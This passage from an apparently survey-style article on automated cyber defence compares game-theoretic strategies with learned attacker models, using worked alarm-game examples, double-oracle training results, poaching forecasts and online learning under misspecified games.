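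*Adaptive Cyber Deception* (2020), from the same group, then used the cognitive model to improve the defence by adapting the warnings to what each player had experienced so far. The model predicted that people would obey false warnings more often under this scheme than under the game's fixed one, and experiments with people confirmed this.

This is good evidence that a model of human choice can improve on a game solution when both work on the same task. But obedience to false warnings is an incomplete measure of protection, so a defender would also need to count successful attacks. In the example with λ at 1, halving the rate of false warnings raises the share of them that players obey from 50% to 61%, but it also raises successful attacks from 44.7% to 46.6% of opportunities, because more unmonitored computers carry no warning.

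The game also gives the defender information that a company would rarely have. The cognitive model receives data on every choice a player makes, including decisions to withdraw. On a real network, an intruder who looks at a server and leaves it alone may produce no record, and may not return often enough for a model to learn their habits.

### Defenders against newly trained attackers

In the CAGE competitions, defenders trained against one scripted attacker often did badly against another. Attackers that learn cause the same problem. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes a defender that did well against an attacker trained with one standard method but poorly against one trained with another. Defenders that trained alongside a capable attacker often did better than those trained in isolation.

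Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, tested this systematically. They used the double-oracle method, in which attackers and defenders repeatedly train best responses to each other. In their version, several training methods can produce responses in each round, so a defender has to withstand attackers from all of them. It can also compare defenders built by different research teams.

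Training so many responses is slow, because an attacker may take dozens of steps before it earns anything. Palmer and colleagues speed this up by adding a small payoff for progress. If Φ(s) is a rough score for how promising state s is, a step from s to s′ earns an extra

δΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An attacker who moves from a laptop to an administrator's account gets an immediate bonus, and loses it if the defender takes the account back. Over a long intrusion, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on the starting state, so every strategy gets the same total bonus. The best response therefore stays the same, and the learner finds it sooner.

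*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for a multiple-response system from BAE Systems. The final defender uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several generations of trained programs with probabilities taken from a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability here means how much the attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best new attack that training can find.

| Simulator | How the new attackers learned | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
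|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two rows use different payoff scales, so only the change within each row is informative. Both changes are large. The initial figure for CAGE shows how much a new attacker could gain against a defender that had not yet been through this process. The final −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones, so training may have missed a better attack. It can't be the true exploitability, which is never below zero because an attacker can always keep its current methods.

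The double-oracle method is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium only if each new strategy is an exact best response, and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that computing an exact best response is intractable in a large network game. Researchers instead stop training after a while and use the strategy learned so far.

*PoolFlip* (2025) applies a similar loop to a simulator based on FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of one machine. It reports that the resulting defenders were more robust against a varied set of opponents. Together, these results make a fairly strong case for training defenders against attackers that adapt rather than a fixed list of attackers.

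These results don't show that training a defender to reduce exploitability is better than learning from real intrusions, because the defender is also judged by its exploitability. A defender fitted to records of real attackers might score badly on that measure and still do well against the intruders a company usually meets.

### Poachers in a national park

The closest comparison in the field comes from wildlife protection, where rangers decide which parts of a park to patrol. Poachers choose where to set snares, much as intruders choose targets, and rangers record what they find. Behavioural models of poachers can use the number of animals in an area, its distance from the poacher's starting point, and how often rangers patrol it.

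*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared the predictions of 41 models over two years, using records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Recent research had mostly used models similar to quantal response. An ensemble of decision trees, which assumes much less about how poachers choose, predicted attacks better. It also gave rangers rules they could read and check.

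The researchers then had rangers use the predictions on patrol for a month. The rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set. The model was useful, but no second group of patrols followed a different model over the same ground, so the field test can't show how much of the success was due to the decision trees.

Protecting a national park differs from protecting a computer network, and De Nittis and Trovò list three ways it also differs from protecting airports and other infrastructure. Many poachers attack repeatedly, and they generally do little surveillance beforehand and put less effort into each attack. Rangers therefore have more data on attacks than airport police do.

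These conditions resemble mass attacks on computers, so the result supports using flexible learned models against such attacks. It is weak evidence about an intruder who has spent months preparing to steal one manufacturer's designs.

Like security records, the rangers' records cover only the places that someone is watching, so forecasts based on them may fail once the patrols change.

### How much to trust a forecast

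None of these tests gives a defender a reason to use only one approach. In *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning predicts attackers better when there is a lot of data, while game theory is better at choosing a strategy under uncertainty. They found that little work had combined the two.

One method for combining the two approaches comes from poker. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows a learned model with probability ω and otherwise chooses its own best strategy. The player then solves this modified game. At ω = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium, and at ω = 1 it is a best response to the learned model.

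Combining the two approaches in a zero-sum game can produce a strategy that provably does at least as well against the modelled opponent as any other strategy that is equally safe in the worst case. In poker, giving up a little of the winnings against that opponent made the player much less exploitable.

The alarm game shows how much confidence a forecast needs. Suppose a company's records show attacks on 10% of days. With probability ω, that rate holds whatever the company does. Otherwise, the attacker sees the company's alarm rate and best-responds. If the company never raises the alarm, its average payoff is

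−0.5ω − 5(1 − ω) = −5 + 4.5ω.

If it commits to raising the alarm 5/6 of the time, an attacker who best-responds stays away (assuming, as before, that an indifferent attacker waits), and the company loses only the 5/6 it spends on alarms. An attacker who follows the forecast still attacks on 10% of days and gets past the defence a sixth of the time, which costs another 1/12. The average payoff is therefore

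−5/6 − ω/12.

| Probability that the forecast holds (ω) | Never raise the alarm | Raise it 5/6 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | −2.75 | −0.88 |
| 0.8 | −1.40 | −0.90 |
| 0.9 | −0.95 | −0.91 |
| 0.95 | −0.73 | −0.91 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.92 |

Switching off the alarm is better only when ω exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. It gains the company about 0.42 if the forecast holds and loses it about 4.17 if the forecast fails, so the odds that the forecast holds must be more than ten to one. No alarm rate between zero and 5/6 does better than both of those rates at any ω, because a best-responding attacker still attacks every time when the rate is below 5/6, and the company pays for some alarms without deterring anyone.

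The threshold is slightly lower if the attacker can't observe the alarm rate. Both sides then choose at the same time, as in the poker method, and the company should switch off the alarm once ω exceeds 8/9. When ω is 8/9, even a free attacker who attacked every day would bring the overall attack rate only to 20%, the rate at which an alarm becomes worthwhile.

The hard part is estimating ω. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), Johanson and Bowling let a player trust the model more in situations with more observations. This deals with small samples, but it doesn't help a company that has always used the same alarm rate. Such a company would have to vary the rate or judge ω from the type of attacker it expects.

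### Training a forecast for its use

A learned model is usually trained to predict attacks as accurately as possible, and the defender then uses its predictions to choose a defence. The most accurate model may not lead to the best defence, because only some errors change the defender's choice.

Suppose attackers ignore the company's defences and strike on 2% of quiet days and 30% of busy days. In the alarm game, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 20%.

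| Model | Forecast for quiet days | Forecast for busy days | Mean squared error | Payoff on busy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 0.0072 | −1.5 |
| B | 10% | 45% | 0.0145 | −1.0 |

Model B has twice the error of model A but leads to the right decision on both kinds of day. A company using model A leaves the alarm off on busy days and loses an extra 0.5 each time.

Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, train the model on the defender's payoff instead of its accuracy. During training, the program predicts how attackers will respond, solves for the best defence under that prediction and estimates the payoff. It then adjusts the model in the direction that improves this payoff. If θ stands for the model's parameters, q for the predicted attack probabilities, x for the chosen defence and U for the defender's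 payoff, the direction comes from the chain rule:

dU/dθ = (dU/dx)(dx/dq)(dq/dθ).

The middle term measures how the best defence changes when the forecast changes, so an error that leaves the defence the same has no effect on training. When data were limited, this method gave defenders a higher expected payoff than the usual two-stage method, both in theory and in experiments. With enough data, a flexible model can become accurate everywhere, so choosing which errors to avoid helps less.

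This approach suits security, where data on the attacks that matter most are often scarce. But it makes the model depend on the defender's payoffs, so a company that starts valuing its design files more has to retrain it. The model is also still a forecast, so training it on attackers' old responses to defences offers no protection if those responses change.

### Revising the game during an attack

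When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But NotPetya's purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate a misspecified game, in which the defender's list of possible models leaves out the true one.

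Their method, conjectural online learning, revises the game while it is being played. The defender starts with probabilities for different versions of the game, which may differ in how often attacks succeed or how many alerts they produce. It also has probabilities for how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the latest alerts and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
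2. It draws one version of the game at random, using the updated probabilities, and works out what the attacker would do in it.
3. It calculates its own best actions for the next ℓ steps, assuming that it will then return to a simple base strategy.
4. It carries out the first of those actions and starts again.

The defender never has to solve the whole game, which would take too long for a large network. Hammar and colleagues prove that if conditions stay the same, the defender's beliefs settle on the versions of the game that best fit what it observes. If the strategies settle too, the result is a variant of the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player acts as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit its observations as well as any it considers.

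The best-fitting option on the defender's list can still be wrong. Suppose an intruder causes many alerts in 25% of hours, but the list contains only 15% and 60%. After 20 hours of a known intrusion, five of them with many alerts, the data are about 80 times as likely under 15% as under 60%. The defender will become almost certain of a figure that is too low, but will still be better off than one who assumed 60% from the start and never checked.

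There is also a bound on how far the defender's strategy can be from the best response. If the conjecture correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, the remaining shortfall is at most

2δ<sup>ℓ</sup>/(1 − δ)

times the shortfall of the base strategy, where δ is the discount factor. With δ at 0.5, looking three steps ahead guarantees that the shortfall at least halves. With δ at 0.9, the bound promises no improvement until the defender looks 29 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with ℓ. The defender may do much better in practice, but for slow intrusions the guarantee itself is weak.

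Hammar and colleagues tested the method on an emulated network with 64 virtual servers and ten types of attack. It adapted to changes in network traffic and did better than Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system, on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked and the number of client requests let through. In simulation, it also settled on a strategy faster than existing reinforcement learning methods. These results are promising for defenders whose networks change often. However, the tests used a zero-sum game with known costs, so the method is better suited to correcting wrong assumptions about alerts and attack speeds than mistakes about motive like the one NotPetya caused.

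Planning can also improve a learned system without a game-theoretic model. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses a planner to decide which server to recover first and a small language model, trained on 68,000 incidents, to write the commands. In three attack scenarios on a five-server network, the combination took 15.1% less time to carry out the recovery than leading language models working alone, and its recovery rate was 33.6% higher. The attack spreads with fixed probabilities in the planner's model, so this test gives little evidence of how the system would perform against an intruder who reacts.

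Lanier and colleagues combine the approaches in the other direction, using a learned payoff predictor to help solve a game. The predictor accounts for 62% of their method's improvement over simulating randomly chosen strategy pairs, and the rule for choosing which pairs to simulate accounts for the rest.

### Choosing by what the defender knows

The table compares the main approaches and combinations by what a defender needs in order to use them and what protection they can promise.

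| Approach | Attack data needed | Knowledge of attacker's payoffs | Computation | Response to something new | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin strategy | None | None | Easy for small games, hard for networks | Safe against new motives, but not against attacks left out of the game | Worst-case payoff within the game |
| Stackelberg commitment | None | Exact values or a reliable range | One linear program per attacker action; often NP-hard on networks | Someone must update and re-solve the game | Best payoff if the game is right and the attacker best-responds |
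| Double-oracle training | None, but needs a simulator | A score for the simulated attacker | Many training runs and simulations | Can find new attacks that the simulator allows | Low exploitability, as far as training can tell |
| Model fitted to attack records | Many recorded attacks | None | Mostly in training | Needs new records | Accuracy on past data |
| Quantal response or instance-based model | Some recorded choices, or assumptions about how people choose | What each option offers, or how past attempts turned out | Light for small games | Can extend to new targets with known features | None if attackers choose differently |
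| Restricted Nash response | Enough for a forecast, plus an estimate of ω | Needed unless the game is zero-sum | Similar to solving the original game | Limits the loss if the forecast fails | In zero-sum games, best use of the forecast for a given level of safety |
| Training on the defender's payoff | Attacks under known defences | None beyond the fitted model | Solves for a defence repeatedly during training | Needs new records | None in the worst case |
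| Conjectural online learning | Live alerts and a list of possible games | Assumed, zero-sum in the tests | Grows exponentially with steps planned ahead | Revises its beliefs continually | Beliefs reach the best fit if conditions stay the same |

For the manufacturer with the design files, the choice of approach depends mainly on which mistake it can tolerate. It can use a forecast to decide which of thousands of software flaws to fix first, since mass attackers will not notice the order and it can correct a poor ranking the next day. It should be more cautious about removing the sensor on its design server based on a forecast that nobody will attack.
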